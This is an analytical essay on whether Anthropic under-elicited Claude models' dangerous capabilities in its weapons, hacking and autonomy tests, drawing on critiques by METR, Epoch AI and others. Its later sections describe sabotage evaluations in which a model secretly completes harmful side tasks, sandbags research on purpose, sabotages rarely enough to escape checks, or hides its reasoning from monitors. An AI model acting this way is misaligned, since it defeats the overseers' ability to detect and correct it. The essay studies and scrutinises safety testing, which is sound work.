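Anthropic conceded that its prompting and scaffolding for Claude 3 Opus were weak, especially in the weapons tests. By Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was describing a much fuller set-up in every domain.

| Tests | What Claude had to work with | Limits that Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, mainly biological | Various tools and scaffolds; extended thinking; prompts that testers revised after studying failures | No search or bioinformatics tools on one set of laboratory questions |
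| Autonomy | Various tools, with examples of how to use them; self-reflection; external memory; revised prompts | Scores not comparable with METR's on RE-Bench |
| Hacking | Command line, Python, a code editor, several terminal sessions at once and standard break-in tools such as Metasploit | Poor results on network attacks without step-by-step guidance |

Extended thinking is a mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering. External memory lets a model save information outside the text it is working with, so it doesn't lose track during a long task. The hacking set-up also resembled Naptime. These are most of the techniques on Stein-Perlman's 2024 list, so the complaint about Claude 3 Opus does not fully apply to its successor.

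The missing biology tools probably made little difference to Anthropic's conclusion. The questions came from LAB-Bench, a public test of skills relevant to laboratory work, and Anthropic already considered Claude's scores too high to rule out dangerous capabilities. Better tools could only have raised those scores.

The network attacks are more troubling. Anthropic treated them as one of its key indicators of catastrophic risk in hacking, because they require a model to explore several connected machines and combine many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the four challenges in 30 tries at each, but Anthropic said it might succeed with more detailed step-by-step guidance. A novice couldn't provide that guidance, so the result is reasonable evidence about novices working alone. It is weaker evidence about an experienced attacker, who could plan the attack and leave the individual steps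 to Claude, or build a scaffold that breaks the work into smaller pieces.

### When more time helps

Anthropic's 2023 policy limited each autonomy attempt to about $1,000, but the company did not state a limit on money, hours or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) when it described the autonomy tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It did say that it had experimented with different lengths of prompt and context, the text a model can take into account at once.

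Longer thinking helps more on some tasks than others, and it helps little when a model doesn't know a fact it needs. Anthropic tested Claude on four sets of LAB-Bench questions and found that longer thinking improved its score on only one, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols. Graders of the bioweapons knowledge questions also observed that extended thinking often didn't seem to produce a better answer.

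On RE-Bench, where a model can test a solution and try to improve it, time matters far more. METR found that DeepSeek-V3's score kept rising as its total time increased. With 16 hours, the model did about as well as OpenAI's stronger o1 did with one hour. METR also expected agents in general to do meaningfully better on RE-Bench with larger budgets than it had given them. So the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet might have scored higher than 0.51 with a larger budget.

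Raising a time or token limit helps only if the model would otherwise reach it. On its general autonomy tasks, METR stopped DeepSeek-V3 after ten hours or 2 million tokens. A commenter on one of METR's later reports believed that OpenAI's o3 had been allowed 16 million tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million, and asked whether Claude would have done better with more. The commenter also recognized that a higher limit would have made no difference if Claude usually submitted its answer long before reaching 2 million tokens. In that case, the testers would have done better to work out why Claude was stopping early.

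### Matching the scaffold to the model

There is no single best scaffold that Anthropic could have adopted and kept. METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but drew too little capability out of DeepSeek-V3, so METR switched to a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. At each step, Triframe has the model write a plan, then propose three commands using the plan and three without it. The model rates each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average.

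The best scaffold for DeepSeek-V3 depended on the task. Triframe significantly improved the model's performance on the general autonomy tasks, but AIDE did better in early runs on RE-Bench, so METR used AIDE there.

A scaffold can quickly become outdated as new versions of Claude are released. On one public benchmark for AI agents, Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost ten percentage points higher in the benchmark's own scaffold than in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The order reversed for Opus 4.5, which scored 78% in Claude Code and 42% in the benchmark's scaffold. The benchmark's maintainers weren't sure why, but they suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models had begun to hinder stronger ones.

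A developer that keeps its scaffold fixed to compare models fairly can therefore underestimate the newest one. For the same reason, outside testers won't always get more out of Claude than Anthropic does. METR did on RE-Bench, at least by its own scoring, but an outsider using a general-purpose scaffold could easily do worse than the company that trained the model.

If testers repeatedly tune a scaffold on the test tasks, it may end up working only on those tasks. METR avoids this in its general autonomy tests by developing scaffolds on a separate set of tasks. It had no such set for RE-Bench, so it did less tuning there for DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic said it studied failures and wrote prompts to address them, but did not say whether it used separate tasks for this from the ones it scored. Some overfitting is tolerable when the aim is to rule out a danger, because it raises the score.

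### RE-Bench after Claude 3.7

Anthropic planned to bring its RE-Bench scores closer to METR's, but it does not seem to have published a new comparison. In the system card for Claude 4, three months later, Anthropic listed its autonomy tests as the hard SWE-bench tasks, METR's task of removing near-duplicates from a file, two internal suites of research problems and a survey of staff who had used the models. RE-Bench had no section of its own. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic listed only the SWE-bench tasks and the first internal suite under AI research and development.

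The internal suite covers similar ground. Its six tasks include speeding up low-level code, training a language model and teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move. Anthropic can set the difficulty of its own tasks and doesn't have to run someone else's test on different infrastructure. But METR's 0.51 had given outsiders a rare chance to compare Anthropic's elicitation with another tester's on the same model. Stein-Perlman had asked developers for such comparisons in the 2024 list.

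METR has continued to run RE-Bench itself. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles pass-or-fail results from METR's published logs and reports pass rates of 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. These figures count passes, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.24 or 0.51. Because Opus 4.6 passes almost every time, a better scaffold would reveal little more of its ability on these tasks, although a weak one could hide it.

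## Whether better elicitation would have changed Anthropic's decisions

Weak elicitation changes a release decision only if the model would have reached a threshold with better elicitation. Suppose a developer requires stricter safeguards for any model that scores at least 50 on some test, and a new model scores 20. Clearing the model without those safeguards was a mistake only if better elicitation would have added at least 30 points. If it would have added 15, the testers did poor work but still made the right decision.

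Crossing the threshold also has to have consequences, and many of Anthropic's test thresholds were only yellow lines, or warning scores. In *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong thread about the company's May 2024 progress report, an Anthropic employee explained that the company had to pause training and deployment if a model reached a yellow line. It could resume once it had stronger protections in place or new tests showed that the model was below the red line.

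A yellow-line test is an easier version of the real one. For example, the employee said, testers might skip registering a misspelled version of Anthropic's web address, because there are only so many good misspellings. A model that passes the easier test may still fail the real one. Better elicitation could therefore have forced a pause and a second round of tests without changing the model's final safety level.

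### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic published its own estimate of how likely Claude 3 Opus was to cross a warning threshold with more elicitation. The table shows this estimate alongside the warning thresholds and the test results.

| Domain | Warning score | Result | Chance of crossing after three more months of elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Non-experts answer over 25% more accurately with the model than with Google alone, or the model beats Claude 2.1 by 25% on one of two question sets | A minor gain for people using the model; better than Claude 2.1 on one new test but under the trigger; worse on biological design | 30%, for at least one weapons line (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) |
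| Hacking | Success at least one time in five in two of six classes of expert task, with transcripts that show expert-level intuition | 30% on one task, with substantial hints | 5% |
| Autonomy | Half of five tasks, each solved at least once in ten attempts | Below the line | 30% |

The biology and hacking scores are from Anthropic's March 2024 model card. The autonomy threshold and the estimates are from its May evaluations report, which forum commenters quote at length. Anthropic may have adjusted some thresholds between the two documents, and it wrote in May that they were likely to change again.

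In the May report, Anthropic said it expected it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. It called the estimates a rough attempt to quantify the gap, assuming no further pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance of crossing at least one line would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 53%. A better scaffold would probably help in several domains at once, which would lower that figure, but it can't be below 30%.

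That is a substantial chance that more work would have changed a test result. But the estimates cover three months of new research on elicitation, so they probably overstate what Anthropic would have gained just by using techniques it already had.

Opus seems to have been furthest from the threshold on hacking. Anthropic's advisers discounted the 30% score because of the hints and because the test assumed the attacker had already reached the difficult last step. Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the hacking tests. With detailed hints about the structure of an exploit, it could often write a script that needed only a few corrections to work. Anthropic thought that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of the failures. Someone would still have to know enough to supply the hints, which is consistent with the low estimate of 5%.

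### What chance of crossing should count

A commenter in the same thread asked what Anthropic would do with a figure like 30%, whether there was a probability at which it would treat the line as already crossed, and how it would decide. The commenter wasn't particularly worried about Claude 3, but thought that because the policy required elicitation close to Anthropic's best, it would be reasonable to count some of the expected improvement in advance, giving less weight to improvements further off.

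An Anthropic employee who had contributed to the estimates thought the company could reasonably carry on "basically regardless of the probability". The yellow line was a buffer before the red line, and the sixfold margin in effective compute was a second buffer. If a model crossed a line in the next round of tests, Anthropic would have to interrupt projects and move staff, but the employee saw this as a consequence of poor preparation, not a danger. The employee also expected Anthropic to rerun the tests early if it found a technique likely to carry a model over a line.

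The employee added that tying a pause to the forecasts could distort them. Anthropic used the forecasts to decide where to put research effort, and people might be tempted to give a lower estimate if they knew a high one would stop the company's work.

This is a good argument if both buffers were sound. Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, so the yellow line may have been the only measured margin in that domain. The argument is also stronger for a model that stays on Anthropic's servers than for a stolen one. A thief who took the weights of Opus could have spent the same three months improving their own elicitation, and a later pause at Anthropic would not have stopped them.

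The 30% figure is also less precise than it looks. The employee's estimates allowed for uncertainty about which yellow lines Anthropic would adopt for the next round, and the employee had been trained in forecasting to avoid very low probabilities. The report describes the forecast as being about the existing lines, and other contributors may have judged those instead. The published figure may therefore combine the chance that better elicitation would raise the model's score with the chance that Anthropic would move the line.

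### The exchange of October 2024

Five months later, Anthropic wrote in its compliance note that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Stein-Perlman replied in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that he didn't believe this, and that the claim was in tension with what Anthropic had written about Opus in May and with its new admission that some tests had lacked basic techniques. But he thought better elicitation was unlikely to have made a model cross a threshold in the last round of tests.

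A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team then stated the company's claim more precisely, saying that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but that the model was far enough below the thresholds that it was unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation.

So the critic and the employee agreed about both the testing and the decision, and only the official sentence was wrong. The correction matters because Anthropic could use scores from well-elicited models to forecast how the next one would do. If it had elicited the models poorly but they were far from danger, their scores would justify only the decision at hand. The next model would start closer to the threshold, and testers who repeated the same mistakes might not notice if it crossed.

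A large distance is harder to reconcile with the May forecasts, since a 30% chance of crossing a line isn't low. The employee may have been referring to the red lines, which are further away, or only to the gain from standard techniques. Neither participant gave a figure for the distance. Stein-Perlman's agreement still matters because he had no interest in defending Anthropic's testing, which he criticized in the same passage.

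### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

By February 2025, Claude was close enough to the threshold on autonomy tests that better elicitation could have mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 27 percentage points short on the hard SWE-bench tasks and two successes short, out of 30 trials, on the task of removing near-duplicates from a file.

Better elicitation could plausibly have closed either gap. Ten attempts per task might have been enough on SWE-bench, and on RE-Bench, METR had scored the previous Sonnet much higher than Anthropic did. Neither comparison proves that Claude 3.7 could do a wide range of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but Anthropic's finding that it couldn't is fairly weak in light of both.

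A different finding would not have moved the model to ASL-3, because under the October 2024 policy the two-to-eight-hour tasks were only a checkpoint. Once a model reached it, Anthropic promised to:

- publish an update on its progress toward ASL-3 security
- specify in more detail the safeguards this level of autonomy required
- consider adding capability thresholds for other risks
- test for the full AI research threshold

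Anthropic also aimed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or come close, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It announced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, alongside Opus 4. If better tests had shown in February that Claude 3.7 was at the checkpoint, Anthropic could have been up to three months behind its goal. That would not have blocked the release, but customers and critics would have known that the model was more autonomous than its safeguards were designed for.

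The full AI research threshold was much further away. One way to reach it was to speed up AI progress enough to fit two years' growth in effective compute into one. Anthropic estimated the usual growth at about 35 times a year, the product of 4.2 from computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after the main training. Two years' growth would therefore be 35², or roughly 1,000 times. Stein-Perlman calculated that if computing power grew at its usual rate, all other progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as normal. Better prompts or a better scaffold would almost certainly not have taken Claude 3.7 that far, or enabled it to do an entry-level researcher's whole job.

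A mistake in assessing Claude 3.7's weapons capabilities could have changed its safety level, because reaching the weapons threshold required ASL-3 security and deployment safeguards. In trials on stand-in weapons tasks, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 gave people some help, and it later listed this among the trends that "warranted attention". Anthropic set up these tests better than those for Claude 3 and included a version of the model without safeguards, so there was less obvious room for improvement. The ASL-2 decision was probably right, but the margin was shrinking.

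### Sonnet 4's margin

Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Better elicitation could have changed the decision to use ASL-3 only by showing a need for ASL-4, which Anthropic said it had ruled out.

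Sonnet 4 is the harder case, because better elicitation might have moved it from ASL-2 to ASL-3. Anthropic described Sonnet 4's improvements over Claude 3.7 as more modest and said they remained below the thresholds of concern. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman objected that the company did not explain how it reached this conclusion or which of its many biology tests it relied on. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet was less capable than Opus, but a weaker model could still be dangerous.

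The comparison with Claude 3.7 has a similar weakness. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 had "not improved enough" to need ASL-3. This is reassuring only if Claude 3.7 was well below the threshold. If poor elicitation made Claude 3.7 look safer than it was, the mistake would carry over to Sonnet 4, even if the testers measured the difference between the two models perfectly.

Stein-Perlman's most specific example is LAB-Bench. Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 "saturated" its version of the test, which was therefore no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Three months later, it reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on the same test and didn't mention its earlier judgment. Both statements could be true if Anthropic had changed the threshold or the scoring, but it did not explain the discrepancy.

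LAB-Bench may not have mattered much to Anthropic's decision. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, notes that LAB-Bench's designers did not set out to measure dangerous abilities. In one part, the model has to find an error inserted into a published laboratory protocol, whereas a real attacker could look up the correct version. Dropping the test would have removed one of Anthropic's reasons for calling Sonnet 4 safe without adding much reason to call it dangerous.

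Ho and Berg also found a problem with the threshold in a more realistic test, in which people tried to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, with or without the model's help. Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. That group scored 25%, so people using the model would have needed 125%. Ho and Berg allowed that scores might go above 100%, since Anthropic had not published the range. If they couldn't, no model could have reached the threshold, and perfect elicitation would have made no difference. Stein-Perlman called this threshold and the one for the bioweapons knowledge questions "absurd".

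A commenter under Stein-Perlman's essay also pointed to a post by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, about how current models might have dangerous biological capabilities and what companies should have done differently. The mere possibility of such capabilities would cast doubt on the decision about Sonnet 4, because the policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic.

### Epoch AI's more favorable reading

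Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight AI developers and were less critical of Anthropic. They concluded that the company was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3 to Opus 4. Its testing was also the most thorough of the eight, with ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

They did not think the tests were strong evidence that a model could help an amateur build a bioweapon. About 40% of Anthropic's evaluations were automatically graded question sets, which they thought almost always miss some of the complexity of real work. A low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. With the most common public tests largely saturated, they thought the danger was plausible and hard to rule out.

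Their argument supports Anthropic's caution about Opus 4 but doesn't help its case that Sonnet 4 was safe. If high scores on these tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous, Anthropic needed low scores to clear Sonnet, or a good explanation of why higher ones were harmless. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's essay, who doubted that high test scores reflect real usefulness, couldn't see why Anthropic considered one of the models dangerous and the other safe. His objection goes too far if Opus did much better than Sonnet, as Anthropic reported, because even a crude test can reveal a large difference. But the difference alone doesn't show whether Sonnet was below the threshold.

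Ho and Berg also discuss reasons why high scores may overstate the danger. Skeptics argue that making a bioweapon takes skills that people learn only by doing, and requires well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. If so, Sonnet 4 could have passed every written test and still given a novice little practical help. Ho and Berg consider these objections valid but uncertain. Many people already have access to suitable laboratories, for example, and virologists do not seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than the other obstacles.

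The weapons threshold makes the question harder to settle with a short test, because it concerns what someone with no special expertise could achieve with the model, funding and up to a year of work, compared with what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic said it wasn't sure how gains in its tests translated into real-world help. It relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates and had funded longer studies of laboratory skill.

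Better elicitation could therefore have shown that Sonnet 4's scores were close to its real limits on these tests, but Anthropic would still have had to explain why scores at that level were safe.

### Hacking by Claude 4

Opus 4 solved two of the four network challenges that Claude 3.7 had failed, the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones. Anthropic's other key indicator of catastrophic hacking risk was a group of three simulated networks. Claude 3.7 had already beaten two of them, and Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" on all three. Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4's performance must be high and found Anthropic's reasons for ruling out danger very unclear.

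Results on separate hacking puzzles were also mixed. Opus 4 completed 22 of 39, or 56%, according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*. For a set of challenges about exploiting software flaws, Anthropic wrote that models without those skills were unlikely to carry out attacks alone or give experts meaningful help. That explanation doesn't cover a model that solves about half of a set.

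*Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), a later account of the same tests by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, reports that Opus 4 was markedly better at changing its approach when one failed. A scaffold can partly make up for a model's tendency to repeat itself, so a better scaffold may have helped Opus 4 less than earlier models. The account also describes AI models in general as advancing toward human-level offensive hacking in some scenarios, which makes the missing explanation more important.

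Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking, so even a perfect score for Opus 4 would not have required a particular safeguard. Opus 4 already had ASL-3 protections, although Anthropic had focused its deployment measures on biology. A much higher hacking score for Sonnet 4 could have led Anthropic to add protections voluntarily.

### Whether Anthropic would have acted

Stein-Perlman himself doubted that better tests would have changed much. When a commenter on his essay asked "So what?", he replied that perhaps dangerous-capability tests "don't really matter". He thought good tests were better than nothing, but he didn't expect the results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much, because he considered the companies' safety frameworks weak or at least vague. He wrote that tests might help inform governments, but he doubted it.

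The hacking tests and the autonomy checkpoint fit his description, since neither tied a high score to a required safety level. The decision about Opus 4 is evidence against it, because doubt alone led Anthropic to adopt safeguards it had not applied to any earlier Claude.

A similar doubt about Sonnet 4 would have been relatively easy to act on, because Anthropic had already built protections for Opus 4. It was about to release Sonnet 4 without them. When Anthropic reran biology-related prompts from its harmful-request tests on Opus 4 with the protections switched on, they blocked every harmful response. The prompts were single requests, so the result doesn't show how well the protections would hold up against a persistent attacker.

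## What outsiders can check

Stein-Perlman and other critics have a second complaint about Anthropic's testing, which is that readers usually can't tell how good the elicitation was. For the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic did not disclose whether it had tested the final version. To judge the work behind a low score, a reader would need most of these details:

| Detail | What a reader could check |
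|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the model had finished training and whether it still refused requests |
| Prompts | Whether the testers explained the task properly and left the model room to reason |
| Tools and scaffold | Whether the model had the software a capable attacker would give it |
| Budget | Whether the model ran out of time, tokens or money |
| Attempts | Whether the score is an average or a best result, and how much luck could have affected it |
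| Failure analysis | How many failures came from refusals, formatting errors or giving up early |
| Sample transcripts | Whether the testers' explanation of the failures is believable |

Stein-Perlman's list of good practices includes disclosing details like these, and even one of them can support a specific criticism. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.1 had a graphics chip, a two-hour budget for tool use and a million tokens in a test of designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the same task. Outside reviewers noted that a million tokens cost about $50 for a related model, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They suspected that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability, and asked it to raise the budget, show how the score changed with the budget, or justify the limit. They still agreed with Anthropic's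 overall conclusion. Outsiders could not make a similar estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's autonomy tests, because Anthropic stated no budget for them.

### Claude 4 and the STREAM standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked for details of this kind in three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a standard they helped write for how developers should describe their chemical and biological tests. Three of its 28 criteria cover elicitation. Under these, a report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and a sufficiently detailed account of the elicitation techniques.

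For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the report met each relevant criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements, by vote if necessary, and sent their judgments to the companies for comment. They left out trials with human participants and red-teaming by experts, so their results cover only part of Anthropic's evidence on weapons.

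Even counting partial credit, no test in the Claude 4 report met more than 11 of 23 applicable criteria, the number LAB-Bench met. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19. The table lists some of the gaps and differences the researchers found.

| What STREAM asks for | Claude 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample question and answer | Missing | Missing | Missing |
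| Full details of elicitation | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| The results that would have changed the conclusion | A threshold for each test, but no account of how the results would combine | Missing | Missing |
| Human scores on a virology test | Given | Given | Missing |
| Labeled confidence intervals on the virology test | Missing | Missing | Given |

None of the three developers described their elicitation in full, so Anthropic did no worse than its two rivals on this point. That is a fair defense against singling Anthropic out, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether Claude's scores were too low. The ratings also measure how well a company reports its testing rather than how well it tests, so a company could elicit a model's abilities very well and still get a poor rating. STREAM came out after all three reports, so none of the developers could have followed it.

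The missing sample questions also make elicitation harder to judge. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or reasoning and planning. Without knowing that, readers can't tell how much Claude's score might have risen with longer thinking or better prompts.

Question format can also hide progress. On the virology test, OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers, the biosecurity group SecureBio, later required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

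### Anthropic's doubts about its own tests

A developer can also tell readers how far it trusts its elicitation. Anthropic (2025) did this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own. One of its main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks. Three tests supported this:

| Test | What Opus 4 had to do | Elicitation |
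|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Complete a harmful side task during an ordinary one without being caught | A "moderate effort" with prompts, plus small-scale fine-tuning that didn't work |
| Research sandbagging | Do worse on machine-learning research on purpose without a weaker model noticing | Prompts revised by hand |
| Subversion strategy | Sabotage a task rarely enough to escape occasional checks | The standard prompt only |

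Opus 4 did poorly in the conditions most like real use. But Anthropic said it lacked "high confidence" in its elicitation of these abilities, and that more work on prompts could plausibly improve performance noticeably. Two of the tests were difficult to tune because the model had to balance doing damage against staying unnoticed. However, Anthropic noted that light fine-tuning on similar tasks had produced no practically significant gain in slightly earlier models. It also based its claim on Opus 4's frequent mistakes in ordinary work and its similarity to earlier models.

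METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objects on elicitation grounds to a different claim, that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. METR thought a very expensive scaffold, such as one that took the consensus of 1,000 answers, might make the model reliable on many hour-long software tasks. It called this a minor issue because such a scaffold would be impractical, and reliable work on hour-long tasks would still be far below what sabotage requires.

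METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that outside testers had enough access to match the best performance seen inside the company, and that Anthropic had not withheld any special tools, settings or elicitation methods. These were the right questions about elicitation, and a competent reviewer asked them, but METR could not publish Anthropic's answers. METR interviewed one employee who had not seen the answers and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

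### METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Elicitation was a larger issue in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but one of its two main objections was that Anthropic gave very limited evidence for an upper limit on the model's autonomous abilities. The tests of whether Opus 4.6 could hide its reasoning did not use strong methods such as fine-tuning. Anthropic described its SHADE-Arena result as an approximate upper bound, but METR expected that more training could raise the score.

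Private correspondence settled some questions that the published report had left open. Anthropic had called Opus 4.6 "clearly under-elicited" on the subversion test and said it did not trust the result, but it had not given the score. METR asked, learned that the score was low, and dropped its objection. Anthropic then added information about this to a revised report. Anthropic also told METR that its own SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that the other results had unnoticed problems.

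In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Elicitation was only a small part of the reason. METR mainly criticized the survey of 16 staff members on which Anthropic had mostly relied. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic would therefore have recorded the same result whether every respondent privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

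Five people first gave higher answers. After Anthropic contacted them, four changed to the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic still counted that person as a no in its original summary. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before it fully replaced researchers.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) questions whether the people surveyed could judge elicitation well. They had to predict how much a better scaffold would help, and METR was especially skeptical that they could judge the upper limits of elicitation for a model they had not used much. Anthropic could have built a few better scaffolds and reported how much they helped, though it couldn't have measured three months of future improvements in advance.

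METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use is persuasive, but it did not exist yet when Anthropic decided to release the model.

Anthropic could have vetoed either of METR's 2026 reviews but did not, though METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove sensitive details but not block a review.

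### What Anthropic could safely publish

For every test, Anthropic could publish the number of attempts, the token budget and whether the model could refuse. There would be little downside, because these details are of almost no use to someone building a weapon. Prompts, sample questions and transcripts are harder to publish safely. A question about biological weapons can point to an important step, and a prompt that draws a full answer from Claude could help an attacker do the same.

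Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI has done. Publishing only one of the 33 questions in Anthropic's private set, about 3%, would also limit the risk of questions and answers ending up in the training data of later models. A model that has memorized the answers scores higher without being more capable. In a test meant to rule out a danger, this error is cautious because it overstates the danger, but the developer can no longer rely on the test.

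Tests of software engineering or alignment raise fewer of these problems. The appendix to Anthropic's pilot report on Opus 4 has a section for the prompts and transcripts from its automated alignment audit. Anthropic could presumably also publish transcripts of failed attempts at the hard SWE-bench tasks, since those tasks come from public projects.

Some elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable. For those, Reed and colleagues recommend giving the full details to an independent third party, which could state publicly whether the elicitation followed good practice. METR has made similar statements about redactions. It found the redactions in the pilot report on Opus 4 justified, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement on whether redacted information mattered to its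 conclusions. A statement about elicitation would answer the critics more directly.

A reviewer's statement is worth much more if the reviewer can question the company's account. During the 2025 review, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. Pressure of this kind could have taught the model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

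### When version 3 requires an outside review

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 to be below that threshold, so this rule did not require METR's reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, which may be public or private.

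Reviewers must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They must also assess the redactions. The policy does not require them to assess elicitation, so a review could satisfy it without mentioning the subject. But the policy calls for reviewers who understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and such people would probably raise elicitation, as METR did.

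Under-elicitation could also stop the requirement for outside review from applying. If weak tests made a model appear to be below the research threshold, Anthropic would not have to let outsiders check those tests. A model's abilities in biology don't trigger a mandatory review, no matter how much of the evidence Anthropic redacts.

The condition about redactions doesn't cover evidence that was never in the report. METR found no specific redactions to comment on in the February section on automated research, but that section relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey. Public readers could therefore be unable to judge Anthropic's conclusion even if nothing was redacted.

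In their analysis of version 3 on GovAI's blog, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund call the conditions for independent review narrow. Anthropic's explanation is that no well-established organizations do this work yet. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to work with them. In its June 2026 proposals for regulation, Anthropic (2026) went further than its own policy and wanted governments to require developers to engage external evaluators for their most capable models and disclose the results.

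The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least request one for the next report. He found several of the August report's claims about misalignment hard to evaluate from outside.

The reviewers who questioned the RNA test of Mythos 5.1 were also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version to assess other risks, such as autonomy. They argued that an outside assessor should at least see all the unpublished data behind Anthropic's decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion about the risk.
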